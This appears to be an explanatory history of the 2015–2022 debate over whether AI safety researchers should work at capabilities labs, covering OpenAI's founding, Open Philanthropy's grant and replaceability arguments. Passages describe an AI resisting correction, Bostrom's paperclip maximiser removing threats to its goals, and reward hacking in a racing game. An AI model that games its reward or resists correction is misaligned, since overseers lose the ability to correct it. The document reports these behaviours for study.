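# Should safety researchers work at AI capabilities labs? The debate of 2015–2022

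## The choice and the people who argued about it

A capabilities lab is an organisation whose main research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it also has a safety team. Between 2015 and 2022, people who feared a catastrophe from advanced AI disagreed over whether to take jobs at such labs, above all at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google. Supporters thought a safety researcher could do better work close to the most capable systems and might change how the labs behaved. Critics thought these hires would benefit the labs more than the world.

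Much of the argument took place within effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. People in the debate distinguished capabilities research, which makes AI systems better at tasks, from safety research, which aims to stop them from causing serious harm. The largest part of safety research in this debate is alignment, which means making systems pursue what people intend. Capabilities and safety research always overlapped. *Anonymous advice*, a set of expert answers collected by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives two reasons: some safety work also advances capabilities, and many of the jobs in which people learn enough about AI to work on safety are capabilities jobs.

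### Why some people feared advanced AI

The fear centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and on the more capable systems that might follow it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI could go from human-level to much more intelligent very quickly, and that the result could be an extremely powerful agent whose goals conflict with human interests. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) includes his best-known example, an AI that manages a factory and whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then growing parts of the universe, into paperclips. This requires no malice or misunderstanding, because a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and remove threats to its plans, and people are a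 possible threat and a supply of usable matter. Bostrom concluded that humanity could quickly become extinct. People in the debate speak of existential risk, which covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Staff at GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, found the argument speculative but plausible, and they set out where it could fail. Losing control of an AI seems to require a very broad system, and a narrow one that only analysed scientific papers and proposed experiments might change the world long before a broad one existed. It also seems to require an agent, meaning a system that predicts the consequences of possible actions and picks the one that scores highest, and other kinds of AI might come first. Progress through the range of human ability could also be slow. Chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands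 of players to beating everyone. GiveWell's staff still favoured preparing because the stakes were so large. Doubts persisted inside the field. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who wanted AI safety to keep growing, told 80,000 Hours (2020) that the classic arguments for the risk had received too little scrutiny.

Estimates of the time left until AGI, which people in the field call "timelines", varied enormously. GiveWell cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that, within ten years, machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. If that happened, a student who began a five-year doctorate in 2015 would finish it with at most five years left.

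### The organisations

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AI that would be useful for almost anything. Google bought the company in January 2014. The news report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) puts the price between $400 million and $500 million. Google also had its own research groups, and the most important here was Google Brain, which began in 2011. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind large language models. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023.

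OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and funding commitments of $1 billion. In its launch statement (OpenAI, 2015), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that human-level AI might benefit society enormously, and might do equally great damage if built or used wrongly. On an early mission page, OpenAI described its purpose as building safe AGI.

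The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the oldest of the independent safety groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its official purpose until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI itself. By 2015 its staff were doing mathematical research on how to make smarter-than-human AI beneficial. GiveWell lists MIRI's 2014 revenue as about $1.2 million. Google bought DeepMind that year for more than three hundred times as much.

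80,000 Hours, which began in 2012, advises people who want to do good with their careers. Its staff ranked AI among the most important problems to work on, and they say such arguments led many people to change careers.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, made grants chiefly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the pair's foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It says it has supported work on AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

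### Three routes and three questions

A person who wanted to do safety research could go to a lab, an independent nonprofit or a university. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) names these routes, drawing on conversations with academics, managers in AI companies and the head of MIRI. A lab had the strongest models, the most computing power and colleagues who knew how to use both, advantages that 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) later set out at length. It also paid well, but the employer decided which systems to build and when to release them. Researchers at a nonprofit such as MIRI could choose problems that no company cared about and criticise companies freely, but they lacked a lab's resources and depended on donors. A university offered similar freedom, along with students and a recognised credential, but its researchers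 had much the same shortage of computing power. The choice didn't have to be permanent, and some people planned to learn at a lab and then leave.

"Working with the labs" covered at least three decisions: joining a lab's safety team, joining its capabilities staff, and founding or funding a lab. People in the debate often argued about these as if they were a single decision.

In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours argued that someone on a safety team can reduce risk even at a company that raises it overall, because the job directly addresses the dangers. Capabilities jobs are presumed to increase risk, since their main product is faster progress, so a defence of taking one has to rest on what the person learns, donates or changes from within. Someone considering a job at a factory farm to improve conditions there, an example from 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, faces the same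 moral problem.

Founding or funding a lab is a bigger decision than taking a job at one. One defender of capabilities jobs, whom 80,000 Hours quotes anonymously, noted that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds one part in 6,000. The same person said that the argument did not apply to significant labs or funders. A new lab, unlike a junior hire, can create race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut precautions in order to be first. Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel, key funders of the early safety groups, also invested in DeepMind.

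Whether a lab is good for the world is a separate question from whether a particular person should work there. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, a lab that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, but that this did not settle whether he should work there. He knew safety-focused people at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful, and he thought they were right to be there.

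Some critics reject this separation. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most safety work in the labs "enables or excuses" continued scaling, the building of ever larger models. If so, the verdict on a lab applies to nearly everyone who works there. Carlsmith's position requires that at least some jobs don't enable or excuse scaling. So the disagreement is partly about how much one safety hire contributes to a lab's harm.

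### Counting the effects of one job

It helps to write the arguments down as gains and costs:

effect of joining = (safety work + influence + skills) − (acceleration + legitimation + lost independence)

Safety work is the research itself, including whatever the lab's models and computing power add. The influence term means inside influence, the theory that safety-minded staff can change a lab's decisions, norms and hiring. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought this probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job. Skills, along with contacts and credentials, are part of what people in EA call career capital, which makes later work more effective.

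On the negative side, acceleration includes capabilities spillover, in which work done for safety, or by safety-minded people in other roles, speeds up AI progress. A technique that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, which attracts money for the next model. Legitimation means making a lab's race for AGI look acceptable by lending it one's reputation; critics also call this "safetywashing". Lost independence includes limits on what employees may say in public, co-option (the lab shaping its researchers' beliefs or public speech), and the difficulty of giving up a high salary.

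These amounts mean little without the counterfactual, which is what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the standard example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations and seems to have saved 100 people. Had she turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it, so her real contribution is smaller. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* gives the general rule, which is to count the difference in outcomes between taking the job and not taking it. The philosopher William MacAskill took the idea into academic ethics with *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), whose keywords include harm and integrity.

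Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, called the replaceability consideration "highly suspect". In a comment under that post, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed that people often misused it to argue that working at a dangerous lab does no harm if someone else would take the job anyway, but wrote that 80,000 Hours had never done so. The July 2015 post, however, includes an apology and an admission that in its early days 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this to partly defend potentially harmful jobs.

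The reasoning has several flaws. An employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary. The person who gets the offer is usually better at the job than the next candidate, and so does more harm if the job is harmful. The next candidate also has effects in whatever job they take instead. Every extra willing applicant pushes wages down a little, so employers hire slightly more people. A replaceable worker's impact is therefore usually more than zero but less than the full impact of the job. 80,000 Hours called the typical size of this reduction highly uncertain, and added that most non-consequentialist moral theories forbid harming someone even when another person is ready to do it.

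### An invented candidate

Suppose Leila finishes a doctorate in machine learning in 2018 and worries about existential risk. A lab offers her three years on its safety team, and a university offers her three years of safety research. Let one point be the good she would do in a year at the university, so the university post is worth 3 points. All the numbers in this example are invented. In 2015, 80,000 Hours reported that some safety organisations, particularly those with strong academic ties, found it harder to identify good researchers than to raise money, so assume the university post stays empty if she declines it. The lab has a runner-up, a capable engineer who doesn't think much about catastrophe.

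| | Leila at the lab | Runner-up at the lab | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | +6 | +4 | +2 |
| Influence | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Skills for later safety work | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Acceleration | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Legitimation | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lost independence | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | +7 | +3 | +4 |

On these numbers Leila should join the lab, because a difference of 4 beats the university's 3, but small changes can reverse the result. If her colleagues listen but the lab does what it would have done anyway, her influence falls to 0, the difference drops to 2, and she should go to the university. The difference also drops to 2 if she is so good that her work contributes more to capabilities than the runner-up's would, with her acceleration at, say, −4. But if the lab would have left the post empty without her, joining is worth the full 7 and is clearly the better choice.

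If both candidates joined the capabilities staff instead, neither would do any safety work, and acceleration would be −6 for Leila and −5 for the runner-up. Leila's own total would be −3 and the runner-up's −4, so she would improve on the runner-up by 1 point while doing harm. The replaceability defence of a harmful job relies on this comparison. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the university, which is still better by 2.

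Leila could have checked one part of this by asking the lab what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours suggested, and she might have got an honest answer. She had no way to check the rest in 2018. Her influence would show only when the lab had to give something up to be cautious, and even then nobody would see how the meeting would have gone without her. The harm from acceleration depended on timelines and on what people would have done with the extra time. Losing a month of preparation could matter a good deal if AGI was ten years away and hardly at all if it was forty, and in 2018 an informed person could believe either.

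## OpenAI's launch, a purchased board seat and the first objections, 2015–2017

In early 2015 a race to build AGI was mostly a theoretical worry. DeepMind was trying to build it, and few other companies said openly that they were. On 25 May that year Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange. In June Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He also proposed five people to govern the project, including Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy.

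Musk wanted a counterweight to Google too. Testifying in the lawsuit in 2026, he traced OpenAI to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). Musk lost the case, according to KQED.

OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for researchers before its public launch. Musk and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, both tried to recruit Ilya Sutskever from Google, and Musk later called it one of his toughest recruiting battles (quoted in Fortune, 2023). On the morning of the launch, 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff, and the founders raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day. The $1 billion in funding commitments was also partly a response to competitors. The founders had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a much bigger number so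 as not to sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook.

The founders publicly proposed to address the danger by spreading AI widely. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted their launch statement, which said they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs could together stop an occasional bad actor, but that nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI that went wrong.

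### Alexander's case against open AI

Six days after the launch Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders were worrying about who would use a superhuman AI when it was far from clear that anybody could. His argument has five premises:

1. Some developers will be careful and some won't. Dr. Good will test his AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral wants to finish first.
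2. Carelessness is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good needs a head start, and Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would provide one by joining the careful side.
3. Publication removes the head start. If Dr. Good works out the principles, puts them online and then stops to test, Dr. Amoral downloads them and switches the thing on.
4. AI may go from weak to superhuman very quickly, in what people in the field call a hard or fast takeoff. Alexander imagined an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January that had started building a ring around the sun by 1 February.
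5. Control is difficult. Programs do what their code specifies, which is often not what the programmer meant, and an AI more powerful than its makers might resist correction. The testing has to happen while it is still weak.

The first three premises establish only that careless people get whatever careful people publish. The catastrophe depends on the other two, especially the fast takeoff. A fast takeoff would leave no time to correct mistakes, and it would make wide distribution pointless because the first useful AI would soon be beyond anyone's control. Alexander acknowledged this dependence. If progress was slow, he expected many roughly equal AIs that people could adjust until they cooperated, and he thought OpenAI's model made the most sense in that case.

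His evidence for a fast takeoff was mostly evolutionary. It took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to nuclear weapons. He guessed that human intelligence had run into limits that computers don't have, such as the width of the birth canal. This is suggestive, but the pace of evolution is weak evidence about how fast engineers can improve AI. He also said little about the case in which takeoff is slow but AI is still hard to control. Openness would then give careless developers systems that misbehave, but people would have time to notice.

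He thought the harm that openness was meant to prevent, one company monopolising AI, was small compared with the risk. Microsoft had once looked unbeatable, he argued, and governments break up firms that grow too powerful. He preferred even a world ruled by Larry Page to extinction. If an AI could overpower a government and still obey its owner, he saw that as a reason not to publish the research, because the worst people would get it too.

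The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email that linked to it and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Internal Tech Emails (2026) identifies the sender as Hassabis, who had a commercial interest in the matter as OpenAI's main competitor. Sutskever largely agreed with the warning. In an email to his co-founders, to which Musk replied "Yup", he wrote that if there was a hard takeoff and safe AI was more difficult to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes".

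### Bostrom on openness

Nick Bostrom gave the question a more balanced treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), in which he thanked Hassabis and DeepMind's two other founders for comments. He thought almost any kind of openness was good in the near term, because it let more people use existing techniques at little cost. For the long term, he considered two problems: getting advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to serve the common good.

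He worried mainly that openness would make the race closer. Suppose the controls for an advanced AI take six months to build and test after everything else works. The leading team can do that work and stay in front only if it is more than six months ahead. When everyone has the same algorithms, the lead shrinks, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. A leader also needs some lead to spare if safeguards make its AI slower.

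This argument rests on much weaker assumptions than Alexander's. It requires only that the safety delay be longer than the lead, not that AI go from cow-level to superhuman intelligence in a month, though losing the lead matters more if takeoff is fast.

Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check. He argued that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species. AIs built from the same published code might also share the same flaw, so openness could make the checks fail at the same time.

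But he also saw benefits in letting outsiders take part. Developers can deceive themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on abilities. Outside researchers might correct that bias, and might care more about safety as a public good. Openness would also make it less likely that a small group captured the benefits of AI. Sharing safety techniques seemed unambiguously good to him, while openness about goals and governance was generally welcome and openness about capabilities had mixed effects. Publishing science and code looked dangerous near the end of the race, but much less so early on, when the information would spread anyway.

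That last distinction fits Sutskever's plan to start open and close later. But Bostrom argued that a lab that can stop sharing whenever it likes has made no credible promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was a main reason for favouring openness.

### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy's staff knew these objections, and listed Alexander's essay among their sources when they explained why they had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, which it thought might either reduce or increase the risk. It added that OpenAI's later statements had been more cautious, and that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

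The grant was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on capabilities research as well as safety. In connection with the grant, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger arrangement in response. Its staff wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership and the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety.

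They wanted to be close to an organisation that was explicitly working toward transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did), advanced the state of the art and employed top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. If transformative AI came within twenty years, they thought OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. They found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, and expected a close relationship to be useful in more situations than any single line of research. They also hoped it would bring contacts with leading researchers, better careers for people in safety and more legitimacy for the subject.

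Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, intensive study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. After three years, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was tangibly moving it in that direction.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were among its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the best fits largely on its technical advisers' views, so its judgment of OpenAI depended partly on people who worked there. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the explanation of the grant before publication. Some overlap was hard to avoid in such a small field, and these ties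 don't make the reasoning wrong.

### The chain of inside influence

The grant was the clearest early bet on inside influence, and its reasoning can be written as a chain:

entry → information → trust → a say in decisions → changed decisions

Entry means getting a position at a lab that will matter. The newcomer has to pick the right lab years ahead and still be there when the big decisions are made. Entry also has downsides that remain even if everything afterwards fails, namely the money spent, the endorsement given to the lab and whatever the newcomer adds to capabilities.

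Once inside a lab, a person has to learn of plans while those plans can still be changed. Weekly visits would help, but a director depends heavily on what managers bring to the board. A researcher may know one model in detail but hear about a financing deal only after it is signed.

Trust requires leaders to treat a warning as advice from a colleague. Open Philanthropy counted on shared values to make this possible, and on enough difference in starting assumptions to make discussion useful. But closeness can make people reluctant to object, and trust based on years of agreement may not survive the first serious quarrel.

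A say in decisions means a vote, a veto or something else that leaders need. Karnofsky had a vote, but by 2020 it was one of eight, based on the directors Loeber lists from OpenAI's tax filing for that year in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Most safety researchers have no vote and rely on persuasion or on being hard to replace.

Influencing a lab's decisions reduces risk only if its leaders make a safer choice than they would have made anyway and can keep to it despite competition. A chief executive can be entirely convinced by a warning and still refuse to act on it because the delay would be longer than the lab's lead over its competitors.

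A chain of five steps like this is less likely to hold than any single step. As an illustration with invented figures, if each step has a 0.8 probability of holding once the earlier ones do, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. At 0.6 per step, it is about 0.08. Open Philanthropy was willing to spend a lot of money on a small chance of a very large impact, which is reasonable when failure wastes only money, but its critics thought failure would do much more harm than that.

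### Hoffman's dilemma

Soon after the grant, the blogger Ben Hoffman, a former housemate of Christiano's, argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence.

In Hoffman's account, DeepMind had a comfortable lead that let it take its time over anything dangerous, and it would lose that option if OpenAI became a credible competitor. Each lab would trust itself more than the other, so each would have reason to skip safety steps to avoid losing to someone worse. OpenAI was also publishing its results, which helped developers who might care less about safety than either lab. Hoffman, like Alexander, was thinking mainly of a fast takeoff, in which people get one chance to do it right.

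Hoffman thought it more likely that the research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and talent away from places like MIRI that worked on the problem directly. By his count, the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI and three other safety groups combined. The grant would also take up much of Karnofsky's time, and newcomers who wanted to work on safety would find a capabilities lab dominating the field's public image. Hoffman accepted that OpenAI's ordinary research might then be a fine public good, but he objected to presenting it as a route to safety.

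The two cases leave out the possibility that research leads towards superintelligence gradually, letting safety researchers learn from the intermediate systems. The chance to do so was much of the reason for working at a lab. One commenter, who had worked at a machine learning startup, said that current models were nowhere near improving themselves and that researchers would probably take more care as the danger came closer. Hoffman's worry about racing counts against that hope, since competitors may be least able to slow down when they see the need.

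The claim about diverted money can be partly checked. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, as it recorded in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. That is $1.25 million a year, about as much as MIRI's entire revenue in 2014. OpenAI got eight times as much, but its grant didn't stop the same funder from supporting MIRI generously. Any diversion of talent and attention is harder to trace. OpenAI's research did turn out to matter for advanced AI, so Hoffman's argument about racing is more important than the one about diverted resources. How much OpenAI sped up progress is a separate dispute.

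### What the seat cost

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, discussed a remark that Open Philanthropy had got a bargain. The $30 million it gave for the seat was 3% of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI had given up a seat for so little money, it was getting something else in return, most obviously endorsement by a leading funder of AI safety.

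The blogger behind Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with someone close to the deal, asked for evidence that OpenAI needed any such endorsement, since it had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted. The blogger suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for free because it valued his advice, and charged only to make it easier to turn others away. Hoffman found most of that plausible, but he was thinking about a year ahead, when someone new to AI safety would see OpenAI in Open Philanthropy's safety portfolio, hear no criticism from the other groups Open Philanthropy funded, and conclude that everyone agreed.

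Another commenter, Kelsey, correctly pointed out that a pledge of $1 billion is not the same as having $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) later disclosed that the nonprofit had raised a total of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the sum was about $135 million, Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 22% of it, so Hoffman's inference from a low price fails. But he had also already argued that if the money was a substantial share, Open Philanthropy had substantially enlarged an organisation that he thought increased the risk.

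His point about endorsement doesn't depend on the price. Open Philanthropy itself expected the partnership to lend legitimacy to safety work, and it would presumably lend legitimacy to OpenAI as well.

### Did DeepMind have a comfortable lead?

OpenAI's founders thought they were behind. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes a 2016 email from the trial in which Musk complained that "they" were playing in the Super Bowl and OpenAI in the Puppy Bowl. In February 2016 he put DeepMind's chance of succeeding within two or three years at probably more than 10%.

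The email archives suggest that the lead was more Google's than DeepMind's. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, then separate from DeepMind, had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for training neural networks. He put Facebook's laboratory at 15,000 to 20,000 and OpenAI at 600. DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, and apparently ran short whenever Brain was busy. These were a competitor's guesses, but they suggest that DeepMind couldn't take its lead for granted, since it had at least two well-equipped rivals besides OpenAI, one of them under the same owner. Any lead in ideas was also short because, as Bostrom noted, leading labs published most of their work.

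Hoffman's comparison can hold even if the leader is only slightly ahead, because another close competitor would still shorten the lead. But with 600 chips OpenAI wasn't yet a close competitor in hardware, and its openness may have helped the leader. Sutskever reported in 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms for a published result. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that a lab that couldn't compete with Google but kept publishing "might in fact be making things worse", since Google could copy any advance and run it at scale.

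The founders' response to being behind supports Hoffman's argument better than the state of the race in 2017 does. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to have the best results every year and to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". In January 2018, Greg Brockman wrote in an email that OpenAI must not destroy the world in a close race. In the same email, he proposed growing to 900 people by the end of 2020, from about 40 at the start of 2017. Nobody can now find out whether DeepMind would have used a long lead to be careful.

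### Karnofsky on the board

The emails give one example of how Karnofsky used his board seat. In September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis relayed Altman's account that "Holden was irked" by the idea. Karnofsky had possibly offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, without committing to it, and Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. OpenAI did stay a nonprofit that autumn, but the founders had also just fallen out over how much control Musk would have, which is enough to explain it. In March 2019, a year before the grant's term was due to end, OpenAI announced a company within the nonprofit that would cap investors' returns. Karnofsky had known about the for-profit plan, objected to it and had money to offer, but he seems at most to have delayed it. He may have affected the safeguards around the new company, though that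 is harder to judge from outside.

Other insiders also failed to persuade the board. In *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a newspaper report that the researchers who left to form Anthropic had first asked the directors to push Altman out.

Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in autumn 2021. According to Loeber, he cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic with her brother. OpenAI issued no press release at the time and the exact date is unknown, but his name disappeared from its list of directors between October and November. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board on 8 September and was still a director when it removed Altman in 2023. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, according to the biographical entry *Holden Karnofsky*.

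## Career advisers send people to the labs, 2015–2019

Many computer science students asked 80,000 Hours what to do. Unlike Open Philanthropy, which could get a say at OpenAI by making a grant, they could only offer to work there.

In December 2015, 80,000 Hours did not favour the labs over universities or nonprofits in its advice. It thought AI safety needed strategy and forecasting as well as technical research, so economists, philosophers and historians could contribute too. It did not warn that a job at a lab might do harm. The only risk it named in its summary was that specialising in the field might hurt a career, because academics didn't yet respect the subject. It added that people who left the field would have good options, especially in the technology industry.

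By 2017 the labs were much more prominent. That year Robert Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' director of research, started a podcast, and two of its first three episodes were about careers in AI. In the first of these, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), he interviewed Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Brundage recommended policy jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI because people there could see what developers were building. He thought both organisations were "playing a positive role", and singled out a vacancy at DeepMind.

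Brundage worried about race dynamics, and he wanted developers to accept safety monitoring in return for the latest breakthroughs or computing power. Wiblin asked him whether people could do harm by working in the area. His examples were bad regulation, publicity that made an arms race worse, and amateurs who discredited the subject; they did not include helping a lab go faster.

### Amodei's case for the labs

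That question came up six weeks later in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview with Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety effort. OpenAI had about 55 staff. Its safety team was Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to start.

Amodei told people to choose large research labs over a career in academia, though he admitted to being "a bit biased". The labs had more computing power, and he thought they had been winning the competition for talent and producing the most groundbreaking work. He still recommended a doctorate in machine learning first. He said OpenAI's general view was that you have to be at the forefront of AI to work on AI safety, and that a lab at the forefront is better placed to build safety into the final system.

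The first half of that view is a point about research, that it is hard to study the failures of systems you don't have. The second half is a version of the argument for influencing a lab from inside, and it only works if the lab is still leading when AGI arrives. So OpenAI's reason for doing safety research at a leading lab was also a reason to do enough capabilities research to keep leading.

Amodei did not think this was a serious drawback. He said his own work might speed up AI progress "a little bit", but that the effect was probably minor. When Wiblin asked whether it would be bad for AI to come sooner, Amodei answered that, for safety alone, more time is always better. But he added that some of the hardest problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI, in which case a delay would only postpone the rush to solve them. Wiblin compared this to a student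 who always writes the essay the night before and so doesn't care when the deadline is.

The comparison holds only for work that nobody can start early. Amodei said in the same interview that some safety work could start immediately. Extra years are valuable for that work. Wiblin finished by inviting listeners to apply for coaching to help them get jobs at places like OpenAI, which he called some of the highest-impact roles a person could take.

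### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Amodei had a good example of what people inside labs could produce in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he and five others published in June 2016, shortly before he left Google for OpenAI. Among his co-authors, Chris Olah and Dan Mané also worked at Google, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley.

Amodei told Wiblin that he had been unhappy with how people discussed AI safety. They talked about AGI in terms of utility functions and incentives, which gave machine learning researchers nothing to work on. Many of those researchers thought the subject was about malevolent machines attacking their creators. Amodei had seen a more ordinary kind of failure while working on speech recognition. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech understood Americans perfectly but did terribly with British or Indian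 accents.

The paper describes five problems of this ordinary kind:

- Negative side effects: a system's goal mentions a few things, and it damages others that nobody thought to mention.
- Reward hacking: a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Amodei's example was a boat in a racing game that earned points by hitting targets. It found a lagoon full of targets and circled there without finishing the race.
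- Scalable oversight: people don't have time to check everything a system does, so it has to learn from limited feedback.
- Safe exploration: a system that learns by trying things has to avoid trying something irreversible.
- Distributional shift: a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on, as the speech recogniser did.

Researchers can test a small version of each problem now, and a larger version might matter for AGI. For example, an AGI trained in a simulation would face a distributional shift when it started acting in the real world. Amodei wanted to follow such problems from weak systems to strong ones, updating the techniques along the way. He accepted that very powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own, but was much less confident that anyone could identify them in advance.

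A year later he, Christiano, Jan Leike of DeepMind and three others published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which addresses reward hacking and oversight. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Programmers can easily specify a reward for winning at chess, but not for holding a good conversation. The researchers therefore had a person watch two short clips of the system's behaviour and pick the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions were turned into a reward for training the system. The person then judged new clips, and the process repeated. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from a few hundred comparisons, which took about half an hour to make.

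Leike also reported a failure in the experiments. If people stopped giving feedback while the system was still learning, its behaviour could drift away from anything the second model had been trained on. The second model kept assigning rewards with high confidence, and the system sometimes learned very strange behaviour. This is a good argument for empirical work, because the researchers found a specific weakness they could then try to fix.

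*Concrete Problems* helped make safety a respectable subject in machine learning, though Bostrom's book and new grants had also drawn attention to it. Brundage recalled in 2017 that about three years earlier, doubts about whether there would be any jobs had put some graduate students off. By 2017, top labs were hiring. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) followed the earlier paper's model five years later with a new list of research problems. Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both papers.

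The paper is weaker evidence that safety researchers needed a lab's resources. Two of the six authors were at universities, and proposing research problems takes little computing power. The labs contributed their experience with working systems and their reputation among other machine learning researchers.

The work was respectable largely because it was ordinary machine learning, which also made it hard to separate from capabilities research. Amodei said that learning from human preferences had a safety benefit, because it made goals easier to specify, and that it also let researchers train systems on tasks that had been out of reach. Whether such work sped up AI progress became a major dispute a few years later.

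### Skills first

Leike gave the bluntest advice about capabilities research. He had moved to DeepMind from the Future of Humanity Institute after deciding that experiments were more valuable than theory. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked him when people should switch from mainstream machine learning to safety. He said people tended to rush into safety before they had the skills. He called worries about doing capabilities research in the meantime "overemphasized" and said people should "really just focus on their career capital".

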